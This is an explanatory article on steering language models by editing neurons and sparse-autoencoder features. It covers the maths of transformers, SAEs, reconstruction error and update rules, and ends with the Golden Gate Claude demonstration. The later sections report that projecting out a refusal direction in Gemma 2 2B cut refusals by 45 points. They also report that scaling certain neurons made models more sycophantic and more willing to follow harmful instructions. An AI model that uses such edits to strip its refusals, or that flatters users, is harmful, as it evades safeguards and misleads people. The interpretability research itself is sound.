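# Steering neural networks by editing sparse internal components

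## Networks, their sparse components and what it means to intervene

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on example data. The network consists of a series of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), transforms it and passes the result on, and the last layer produces the output. The number or vector that a unit or layer produces on a given input is its activation. Anyone who can run the network on their own machine can read these activations, and can change them by stopping the computation partway, overwriting a number and letting the remaining layers continue from the altered state.

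Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Some steering methods shift a whole layer at once. Others act on a component, which is any internal unit that a researcher can edit on its own. Research has concentrated on neurons, which are part of the original network, and learned features, which a second, smaller network extracts from the activations. Components are called sparse when only a small share of them is active, or matters, on any one input, so an edit can leave nearly all of them unchanged.

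Such edits offer some control over a model without retraining it. They also help test whether a network consists of parts that people can separate and understand. If a researcher can predict what a component does, turn it up, and get the predicted change and little else, that is evidence that it does. An edit that does nothing, or that changes a dozen other things as well, is evidence against this. Artificial networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because, as Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

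### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program chooses a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the two simplest ways of choosing, which are always taking the most probable token and drawing one at random according to the probabilities.

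Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that keeps one vector, typically thousands of numbers long, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The view goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the residual stream after layer $i$ is

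$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

The starting value $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding, the vector the model looks up for the token. The term $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from other token positions. The term $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately.

Because the blocks only add to the stream, an edit at layer 12, for example, reaches the output both directly and through later blocks. The altered vector stays in the sum, and every later block also takes it as input and may amplify, transform or cancel it. Information also flows only forward along the text, so an edit at one token position can affect that position and later ones but never an earlier one. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's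 internal vector at "bar" is the same in both sentences because the words that would settle the meaning have not come yet.

At the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a table of weights called the unembedding matrix, which gives each vocabulary token a score called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring where transformers store facts, notes that the unembedding matrix converts any residual-stream vector into logits, including one from the middle of the network. Researchers use this to get a first idea of which tokens score highest for an intermediate state, or for a single component's contribution to it.

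### Measuring how far an output has moved

When an experiment concerns a choice between two particular answers, the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Arora and colleagues use it for agreement between subject and verb. After "The parents", a competent model prefers "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it prefers "is". The logit difference has a direct reading in terms of probability, because the softmax total cancels out:

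$$\text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is}) = \ln \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})}$$

A difference of 3 therefore means that the model assigns "are" about 20 times the probability of "is". An edit that moves the difference from 3 to −1 makes "is" the more likely word.

The logit difference ignores every other word in the vocabulary. An edit might reverse "are" and "is" while making some unrelated token far more likely than either, and the measure would not register it. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, covers the whole distribution. With $P$ for the unedited model's probabilities and $Q$ for the edited model's, it is

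$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the edit changes nothing and grows as the two distributions separate. For example, if the unedited model gives two tokens 50% each and the edited model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). On its own, however, the figure carries no information about the kind of change: half a nat of intended effect and half a nat of damage look the same. A researcher who wants to know whether an edit had the intended effect, and only that effect, needs a targeted measure such as the logit difference together with a global one such as KL divergence.

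Cross-entropy loss compares the model's predictions with real text instead of with its own earlier behaviour. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better, and pretraining reduces this loss. A loss of 2.94 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens was about 5%, which is respectable for a vocabulary of a quarter of a million tokens.

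### Neurons

In a transformer, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. The block multiplies its input $x$ by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. The hidden layer in between is usually about four times as wide as the residual stream. Leaving out constant terms, the whole operation can be rewritten as a sum over neurons:

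$$m = \sum_i h_i v_i, \qquad h_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is the vector of weights leading into neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the vector of weights leading out of it. Training fixes both, so only the activation $h_i$ varies with the input. Each neuron therefore adds $h_i v_i$ to the residual stream. If $v_i$ begins (0.5, −1, 0) and $h_i$ is 2, the neuron adds (1, −2, 0) to the first three coordinates. If $h_i$ is 0, it adds nothing. It can't add (0, 0, 1) to those coordinates on any input, because it can only add multiples of $v_i$. A neuron is easy to edit because raising its activation by one unit adds exactly one more copy of $v_i$ to the stream.

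*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured an interpretation of the formula in which $k_i$ acts as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and $v_i$ is a value that represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still uses this interpretation in a study of how language models do arithmetic. A rival interpretation, explained in *KnowledgeDebugger*, treats the hidden layer's entire pattern of activation as a single key instead of giving each neuron its own. The sum does not depend on either interpretation. It also holds for models such as Llama 3, whose MLP blocks compute $h_i$ as a product of two terms, because the outgoing half of the block is unchanged.

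Arora and colleagues distinguish the MLP's activations, the numbers $h_i$, from its output, the vector $m$ produced when the outgoing weights mix all the neurons together. The nonlinear function acts on each $h_i$ separately, which encourages the network's computations to align with individual neurons. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of $m$. Earlier studies that compared "neurons" with other components often used these output coordinates, so their results do not automatically apply to hidden units.

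### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper also cites an older example from an image classifier, where one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Turning up a polysemantic neuron is a poor experiment because this may promote several unrelated things at once.

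A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A layer with $d$ units has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more if they may interfere slightly. The smallest case is a layer with two units and three concepts, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane. When only one concept is present, the vector scores 1 along that concept's direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, so the concept is easy to identify. When two concepts are present together, each scores only 0.5, and the reading becomes uncertain. The arrangement works as long as concepts seldom occur together, and most concepts are rare in most text. It also forces each unit to help represent several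 concepts. Bricken and colleagues found a plausible instance, a neuron that responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Since a passage is rarely in two languages at once, languages can share a neuron with little interference.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and a polysemantic neuron does not prove it. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, in the extreme case by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose every text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which determines a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾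 ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though a single on-or-off neuron cannot represent features as overlapping directions.

Around 2023, much of the field stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit because of polysemanticity and superposition, and began looking for better units. *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024, circulated as a manuscript in 2023) were behind this shift. The reasoning is now contested. Arora and colleagues report that neurons can give descriptions of a model's behaviour as compact as those from learned features, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse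 Autoencoders* (2025) states a similar challenge in its title.

### Learned features and the sparse autoencoder

If concepts correspond to overlapping directions, the task is to recover the directions from the activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version as follows. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one learned feature (some papers say "latent"), and the encoder computes it as

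$$z_i = \max\big(0,\; u_i \cdot (x - c) + b_i\big)$$

The number $z_i$ is the feature's activation. The vector $u_i$ holds the weights that the encoder uses to detect the feature, and $b_i$ and $c$ are constants that training also sets. Taking the maximum replaces negative results with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The decoder then adds up one fixed vector per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation:

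$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. The formula has the same form as the sum over neurons because a learned feature, like a neuron, contributes a variable amount of one fixed vector. The encoder's weights are good for detecting a concept, but Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the decoder's direction is the more natural choice for what the feature represents. People use the decoder direction for steering.

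Training adjusts the SAE so as to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

over a very large sample of activations. The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it is the sparsity term. It puts a price on every active feature, so a feature stays on only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs. Without such pressure the dictionary would be close to meaningless. There are more directions than dimensions, so infinitely many combinations reproduce the same vector, and nothing would favour the combinations in which a few features each account for something recognizable. Researchers usually hold the decoder directions at length one, since the SAE could otherwise escape the penalty by using longer directions and smaller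 activations.

Researchers penalise the sum of the activations as a proxy for the number of active features, but this also pulls useful activations towards zero. Gao and colleagues therefore drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, a method known as TopK. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it. It is the main method in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes the second collection of SAEs for Google's openly available Gemma models. Gao and colleagues also point out that sparsity alone is not enough, because an infinitely large dictionary could devote one entry to every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly using a single entry, yet be useless for understanding the network.

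The scale of these dictionaries has grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Less than a year later, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Many entries in a large dictionary can be dead, meaning that they stop activating. In some of Gao and colleagues' tests without countermeasures, as many as 90% of entries were dead, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which used countermeasures. The Gemma Scope 2 collection, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and its widest dictionaries have about a million entries. Ready-made collections like this one let researchers test an edit without first training an SAE.

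SAEs learn features without being given a list of concepts, so feature names such as "Arabic script" and "baseball" are interpretations that people or other models add afterwards. The standard loss depends only on the layer's activations, not on the network's output, so an SAE can reduce its loss by representing a pattern in the activations that the rest of the network ignores. McDougall and colleagues address this for a few of their SAEs with a short extra round of training that also penalizes the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

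A transcoder resembles an SAE and also has a large, sparse hidden layer, but it learns to produce an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features therefore approximate the block's computation, whereas an SAE's features describe an activation at a single point in the network.

### The reconstruction error and what it costs

An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly. The part that it misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. The true activation is therefore

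$$x = c + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

and only the middle term consists of parts that anyone can name. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* splits the error further, into a share due to features that are absent from the dictionary, a linear share and a nonlinear share. A larger dictionary offers an obvious remedy only for the absent features.

The simplest measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared error of always predicting the mean activation. It treats every direction in the layer alike, although the model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. A more informative test is to splice the SAE into the model by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and running the later layers on the reconstruction. The rise in cross-entropy loss then shows how much the reconstruction error harms the model's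 predictions.

One SAE's published figures show how a reconstruction can look better than it is. The entry *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing learned features, covers a dictionary of 16,384 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The model's loss rises from 2.94 without the SAE to 3.05 with it, and the KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.10. The entry also gives a score of 0.99 out of 1, which compares the damage from the SAE with the damage from wiping out the layer's activations altogether. Almost any reconstruction looks excellent by that comparison, because wiping out the activations raises the loss to 12.44, about as bad as guessing at random from the vocabulary.

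Gao and colleagues make this point with their own largest SAE, which recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance by the same kind of score. They also found that training a language model from scratch to the loss GPT-4 reaches with the SAE in place would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The compute comparison is more informative because the last small improvements in loss take the most compute and account for much of the difference between a strong model and a mediocre one.

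Variance figures can also mislead because a few coordinates of a transformer's residual stream take on enormous values at certain tokens, as Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of all variance in a model's middle layers can lie along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so it scores very high however poorly it reconstructs the rest. If $w$ is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the reported error understates the error everywhere else by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w$ is 99.89%, the factor is roughly 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

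| Model | Variance unexplained, all directions | Variance unexplained, outside the dominant direction | Rise in loss when spliced in (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.7% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

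*Reconstruction error in SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on the middle layers of seven models.*

A 0.08-nat rise in loss means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 8% on average, and a 0.238-nat rise means it falls by about 21%. These SAEs are small by current standards. Their dictionaries are only four times as wide as the residual stream, and they were trained on 5 million tokens, so the exact percentages should not be applied to the large public collections. The distortion also occurs in those collections but is milder. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported share. Part of the rise in loss is avoidable. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the rise shrank by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B, though for most of the other models the reduction was 11%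 or less.

Delisle and Tan also found that SAEs with different random starting points reconstruct the dominant direction from different sets of features. More generally, only 44% to 68% of the features in one of their dictionaries had a close match in another that differed mainly in its random start. Unlike a neuron, a learned feature therefore depends partly on the particular SAE training run.

A researcher who steers a model by replacing an activation with an edited SAE reconstruction changes the model twice, once through the edit and once through the reconstruction error, which is everything the SAE failed to capture. Jørgensen and Hansen, among others, avoid the second change by adding the error back after the edit, but the error remains a part of the activation that no edit to a learned feature can change.

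### Why an intervention shows more than a correlation

Most descriptions of components begin with observation. A researcher collects the texts on which a component is most active and names the component after what they have in common. This evidence can be strong. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a learned feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

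Even so, such figures show only that the feature and the script occur together. A fuel gauge tracks the petrol in the tank, but pushing the needle to "full" adds no petrol. Similarly, a component may follow a concept closely while its outgoing vector is too small to matter, or while later layers don't use it. It may also be active only where other components have already determined the output. Learned features carry a further risk because an SAE trains only on activations and could pick up patterns in the text that the network doesn't use. Researchers can test for influence by changing the component and leaving everything else as it was. If the output changes, the component influenced it in that run.

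Bricken and colleagues intervened on the Arabic-script feature in two ways. First they set it to zero on passages where it was active, and the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Then they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, a text with an obvious continuation and no Arabic, and held the feature at the highest value they had observed. The model's output changed in line with the feature's name. The SAE had never had access to the model's outputs, so its training could not have built in this agreement.

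Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. Clamping holds a component at a chosen value whatever the input. A third common intervention, the interchange, copies a component's value from one input into the run on another. For example, a researcher might take a component's activation on "The parent", insert it while the model processes "The parents", and see whether the logit difference moves from "are" towards "is". Ablation tests whether the model needed the component on that input, while clamping tests whether the component can cause an effect. A component can pass one test and fail the other. Clamping can also push a component beyond its natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs, and an effect that appears only there may reveal little about how the network normally works.

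*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap between detecting a concept and causing it to appear in a model's output. Ten AI agents searched a dictionary of 131,072 learned features in Gemma 2 9B for the one that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. During the search, they could measure when features were active but could not try out an edit. The benchmark then scored each choice on three measures. Activation rank reflects how strongly the feature responds to texts about the concept, relative to all other features in the dictionary. Selectivity measures how well the feature's activation separates texts about the concept from similar texts that are not, with 100 for perfect separation. The steering score measures how much more strongly the concept appears in the model's output when the feature's decoder direction is added, compared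 with the unedited model or an equally large push in a random direction, whichever scores higher.

The agent with the best selectivity, Kimi K3, scored 92.91, close to the 98.92 of features that human experts had picked. Its features detected the concept almost as well as the experts' but had about half the effect on what the model wrote, with a steering score of 30.26 against 57.75. Some of the experts' features came from public presets for steering, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, the agents' features had passed a demanding test of correlation, and that test was a poor guide to how much each feature could change the output.

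## How an edit is written into a layer

In practice, an edit is a few lines of code attached to one layer. Each time the network runs, this code (a "hook") receives the layer's activation $x$, changes it and passes the changed version on. When the edit targets a single component, the change normally lies along that component's own vector, which is $v_i$ for a neuron and the decoder direction $d_f$ for a learned feature $f$. For a learned feature, the edited activation is

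$$x' = x + \delta\, d_f$$

where $\delta$ is the number of copies of the direction that the edit adds or, if negative, takes away. The edits below differ mainly in how they set $\delta$. The exact procedure for writing the new value is the update rule, and two rules that both "turn a feature up" can leave the layer in different states.

### Adding a direction

The simplest rule adds the same amount whatever the input:

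$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_f$$

Tan and colleagues tested their agents' features this way, and it is the default method in Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a public tool for picking a feature and comparing the normal and steered replies. The SAE only supplies the direction. The activation never passes through the SAE, so it cannot pick up the SAE's reconstruction error, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) adds decoder directions for this reason.

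The drawback is that the feature's final value depends on its starting value. Adding 3 nominally takes a feature from 0 to 3 on one token and from 10 to 13 on the next. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses a feature where it is active, but where the feature is already at zero, it pushes the layer towards a state that the SAE cannot represent with that feature, because feature activations cannot be negative.

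### Clamping a feature and keeping the error

Clamping fixes the final value instead of the amount added. Jørgensen and Hansen write out the procedure, which they take from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The code first runs the SAE and computes the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then replaces the feature's activation $z_f$ with the chosen value $a$, leaving all the other feature activations alone. Finally, it decodes the altered list and adds the error back:

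$$x' = c + a\, d_f + \sum_{i \neq f} z_i d_i + e$$

The original activation was the same sum with $z_f$ in place of $a$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the constant, the other features and the error, which leaves

$$x' = x + (a - z_f)\, d_f$$

Clamping a feature to $a$ therefore adds its direction, scaled by an amount that depends on the token. The amount is $a$ if the feature is inactive and zero if it already equals $a$. The code can calculate this amount from the encoder's value for that feature, without running the decoder.

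This holds only if the edit keeps the error $e$. Without it, the result is $x + (a - z_f)\, d_f - e$, so the activation changes even when $a$ equals $z_f$. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so leaving out the error could have discarded up to 35% of it at every token.

The value $a$ can also be negative, so that the edit adds a negative multiple of the direction, even though the encoder never produces a negative activation. Templeton and colleagues tried this with a feature that responds to errors in code. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. Clamping it to a large positive value on correct code made the model produce a false error message.

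The same rule works for transcoders. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), each intervention is defined by a layer, a token position, a feature and a target value. The edit multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the difference between the target and the current activation, then adds the result to the residual stream. A target of zero ablates the feature, and a positive constant amplifies it.

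### Multiplying a neuron's activation

Researchers often scale neurons instead of setting them to a fixed value. If a factor $s$ multiplies the activation $h_i$, the MLP block's output changes from $m$ to

$$m' = m + (s - 1)\, h_i v_i$$

A factor of 1 leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged, and a factor of 0 removes it. A factor of 3 changes a contribution of (1, −2, 0) to (3, −6, 0).

Scaling can only strengthen or weaken a neuron's existing activation, so a neuron at zero stays at zero, whereas clamping could switch it on. Scaling therefore disturbs the model less than clamping on inputs where the neuron is barely active, but it is less suitable for testing whether switching on an inactive neuron can cause a behaviour. In models such as Llama 3, where the activation is a product of two terms, it can also be negative, and a factor above 1 then makes it more negative.

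Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, scaled the activity of neurons that predict hallucinations (plausible but false answers) by factors from 0 to 3. In six language models, higher factors generally made the models more compliant. They accepted more false premises, gave way more often when a user doubted a correct answer, and followed more harmful instructions, although the rise was not always smooth. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) used the same rule on three models but measured hallucinations directly. Setting the factor to 0 changed the hallucination rate by only 0.0019, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The two results are compatible because they concern different behaviours, but the second gives reason not to assume that neurons that predict hallucinations also control them.

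### Zero and mean ablation

Zero and mean ablation differ only in the value they write, where $\bar{z}_f$ is the feature's average over a dataset:

$$x'_{\text{zero}} = x - z_f\, d_f, \qquad x'_{\text{mean}} = x + (\bar{z}_f - z_f)\, d_f$$

For a neuron, $h_i$ replaces $z_f$ and $v_i$ replaces $d_f$. The mean version keeps the component's average contribution and removes only the information about the particular input.

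Whether zero or the mean is the better "off" value depends on the component. If a neuron's activation always lies between 3 and 4, later layers have never received a zero from it. Zero ablation may then disturb them for reasons unrelated to the neuron's role, so the mean is safer. But if a neuron is at 0 on half of all tokens and at 8 on the other half, its mean of 4 never occurs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that projects differ in which value they use, and cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that both take a model too far from activations that could arise. The objection to zero is weaker for a learned feature, which is zero on most text.

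### Projecting a direction out

Ablating a feature removes the amount that the encoder attributes to that feature. Projection removes everything that lies along the direction, whatever put it there. For a direction $d$ of length one,

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\, d$$

After this edit, $x' \cdot d$ is zero. Adding $(q - x \cdot d)\,d$ to $x$ instead sets the projection to any other value $q$. Projection doesn't require an SAE, so researchers also use it on directions from other sources, such as the difference between a layer's average activations on two kinds of prompt.

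Neuronpedia offers two variants. One multiplies the part of the activation along the direction by the chosen strength, so a strength of 0 removes that part and a strength of 1 leaves the model unedited. The other caps the projection, acting only when it exceeds a set limit. A strength of 1 therefore changes nothing under the first variant but adds one copy of the direction under the default method, so a strength setting cannot be interpreted without knowing the update rule.

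### Interchange

An interchange takes the new value from another run of the model. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) calls the input that supplies the value the source and the input that receives it the base. In these terms, the edited activation is

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + (z_f^{\text{source}} - z_f^{\text{base}})\, d_f$$

The researcher then compares the output with that of the unedited base. Copying a layer's entire activation is a much broader interchange because it carries over every component at once.

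Interchange inserts a value that the model produced on a real input, so nobody has to guess how large the value should be. The rest of the activation still comes from the base input, however, and the combination may be one that no input would produce. Interchange also needs pairs of inputs that differ in the right respect and little else, like "The parent" and "The parents". People usually have to write these pairs by hand, and *Information Flow Routes* points out that the results vary with the templates they choose.

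### One activation, seven edits

A layer with two coordinates and two learned features is enough to show how the rules differ. Let the decoder directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, both of length one, let the constant $c$ be zero, and let the features have the values 1 and 2. The reconstruction is then

$$\hat{x} = 1 \cdot (1, 0) + 2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)$$

The actual activation is $x = (2.3, 1.5)$, so the error is $(0.1, -0.1)$. Every edit in the table acts on feature 2.

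| Edit | Copies of $d_2$ added | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 copies | 3 | (4.1, 3.9) |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | (4.1, 3.9) |
| Multiply by 3 | (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 | (4.7, 4.7) |
| Interchange, source value 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | (2.9, 2.3) |
| Mean ablation, average value 0.5 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | (1.4, 0.3) |
| Zero ablation | −2 | (1.1, −0.1) |
| Project the direction out | −2.58 | (0.752, −0.564) |

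The first two edits give the same result only because feature 2 starts at 2. On a token where the feature was inactive, the addition would still add 3 copies, but the clamp would add 5.

Zero ablation leaves (1.1, −0.1), which is feature 1's contribution of (1, 0) plus the error. Projecting out $d_2$ also removes the part of feature 1 that lies along $d_2$. The activation's projection on $d_2$ is $2.3 \times 0.6 + 1.5 \times 0.8 = 2.58$, of which feature 2 supplies 2, feature 1 supplies 0.6, and the error supplies −0.02.

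If the superposition hypothesis is right, such overlaps occur throughout real networks, although most are much smaller than 0.6. Ablation is then the better way to test a single feature, provided that the SAE has divided up the activation correctly. Projection is better when a researcher wants to be sure that later layers receive no signal along a direction and can accept some damage to the features that overlap with it.

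### Which layer and which tokens

A feature is usually edited at the layer on which its SAE was trained. Its direction can also be added at other layers because the residual stream has the same width throughout, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* tests directions from one layer at several others. Most researchers edit layers near the middle of the network. Templeton and colleagues expected to find abstract features there, and many later layers can still act on the edit.

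Adding a direction at a single layer can be enough, because the addition persists in the residual stream, but a direction removed at one layer can come back, because later blocks may write it again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests both kinds of edit in a study of why Llama 3.3 70B sometimes asks for clarification when it could answer a request. The direction it edits is a difference between average activations, not a learned feature, but the arithmetic is the same. Adding a vector along this direction at layer 40 of 80, about as long as the typical activation there, raised the rate of such replies from 40% to 86% on 50 test prompts. Subtracting a vector of the same length lowered the rate to zero. Projecting the direction out at all 80 layers cut the replies from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data were swapped. Projecting out a random direction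 had almost no effect.

An edit's effect can depend heavily on how many layers and token positions it covers. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) projected out a direction associated with refusing instructions in Gemma 2 2B. When they did this at one layer, on the last token of the prompt, refusals fell by 5 percentage points. When they did it at every layer and every position, refusals fell by 45 points. Anyone who had tried only the first edit would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered. The comparison changes layers and positions together, so it doesn't show which made the difference.

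Methods differ in which token positions they edit. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every position, as do Jørgensen and Hansen, who explicitly include the marker that opens every text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds the direction at every position except the first. Neuronpedia lets the user decide whether to edit such special tokens. Narrower edits change only the tokens that matter for the question, such as the last token of a person's name.

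### Whether the edit lasts while the model writes

In steering, the hook usually stays in place during generation, so it edits every new token as well as the prompt. A researcher can also edit only the prompt and let the model write its reply without further edits.

A prompt-only edit continues to affect the model after the prompt. As Jørgensen and Hansen explain, a transformer doesn't need to recompute its internal vectors for earlier tokens at each step. Programs therefore store the results that later tokens will need, and the attention blocks keep using them. If the edit altered those results, it influences every token that follows, even though the hook is no longer active. The text already generated also becomes part of the input and can lead the model to continue in the same way. To undo an edit halfway through a reply, the program must remove the hook, recompute the stored results,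 and delete any steered text.

A new conversation without the hook uses the original model. A constant addition could be made permanent, since it adds the same vector to the layer's output at every position. A clamp is harder to build in because the amount it adds depends on the feature's current value, which the encoder has to compute for each token.

### Why the feature may not read back at the requested value

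After clamping a feature to 5, a careful researcher may run the encoder on the edited activation to check the result. The answer is often not 5. The clamp writes along the decoder direction $d_f$, whereas the encoder detects the feature with a different vector, $u_f$. Adding $\delta$ copies of $d_f$ therefore changes the encoder's score by

$$\delta\,(u_f \cdot d_f)$$

The factor $u_f \cdot d_f$ is the feature's gain, and SAE training does not force it to equal 1. In the two-feature example, suppose the encoder's weights for feature 2 are (0, 0.5) and its constants add 1.25. On the original activation, the encoder gives $0.5 \times 1.5 + 1.25 = 2$, as it should. After the clamp to 5, it gives $0.5 \times 3.9 + 1.25 = 3.2$. The gain is 0.4, so adding 3 copies of the feature's decoder direction raises the encoder's output by only 1.2.

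Real features can be further off. Che and Li studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to names the model doesn't recognize, and found that adding 400 copies of its direction raised the encoder's score by about 113, a gain of about 0.28. Thresholds cause further mismatches, because a JumpReLU encoder returns zero for any score below the feature's threshold. It also can't return a negative value, even when the feature is clamped to one. Editing one feature also shifts the readings of other features whose encoder vectors overlap with $d_f$.

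One remedy is to divide the requested change by the gain, which makes the written change about 3.5 times as large for the feature above. Che and Li do this when they need a single feature to reach a particular reading. For groups of features, they also try a rule that searches for a change to the activation that makes every re-encoded value match the requested one. Later layers receive the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so a match does not make the edit more faithful to the network. In one of Che and Li's tests, the rule with the closer match reproduced the model's natural behaviour less well.

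### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The best-known example of clamping is Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million features. One feature responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages, and more weakly to other bridges and nearby landmarks. They clamped this feature to 10 times its highest observed activation in the SAE's training data, at every token position, and kept the reconstruction error. When asked about itself, the model then said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

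For 24 hours that same week in May 2024, Anthropic gave the public access to a version of the model with the feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes some of its replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

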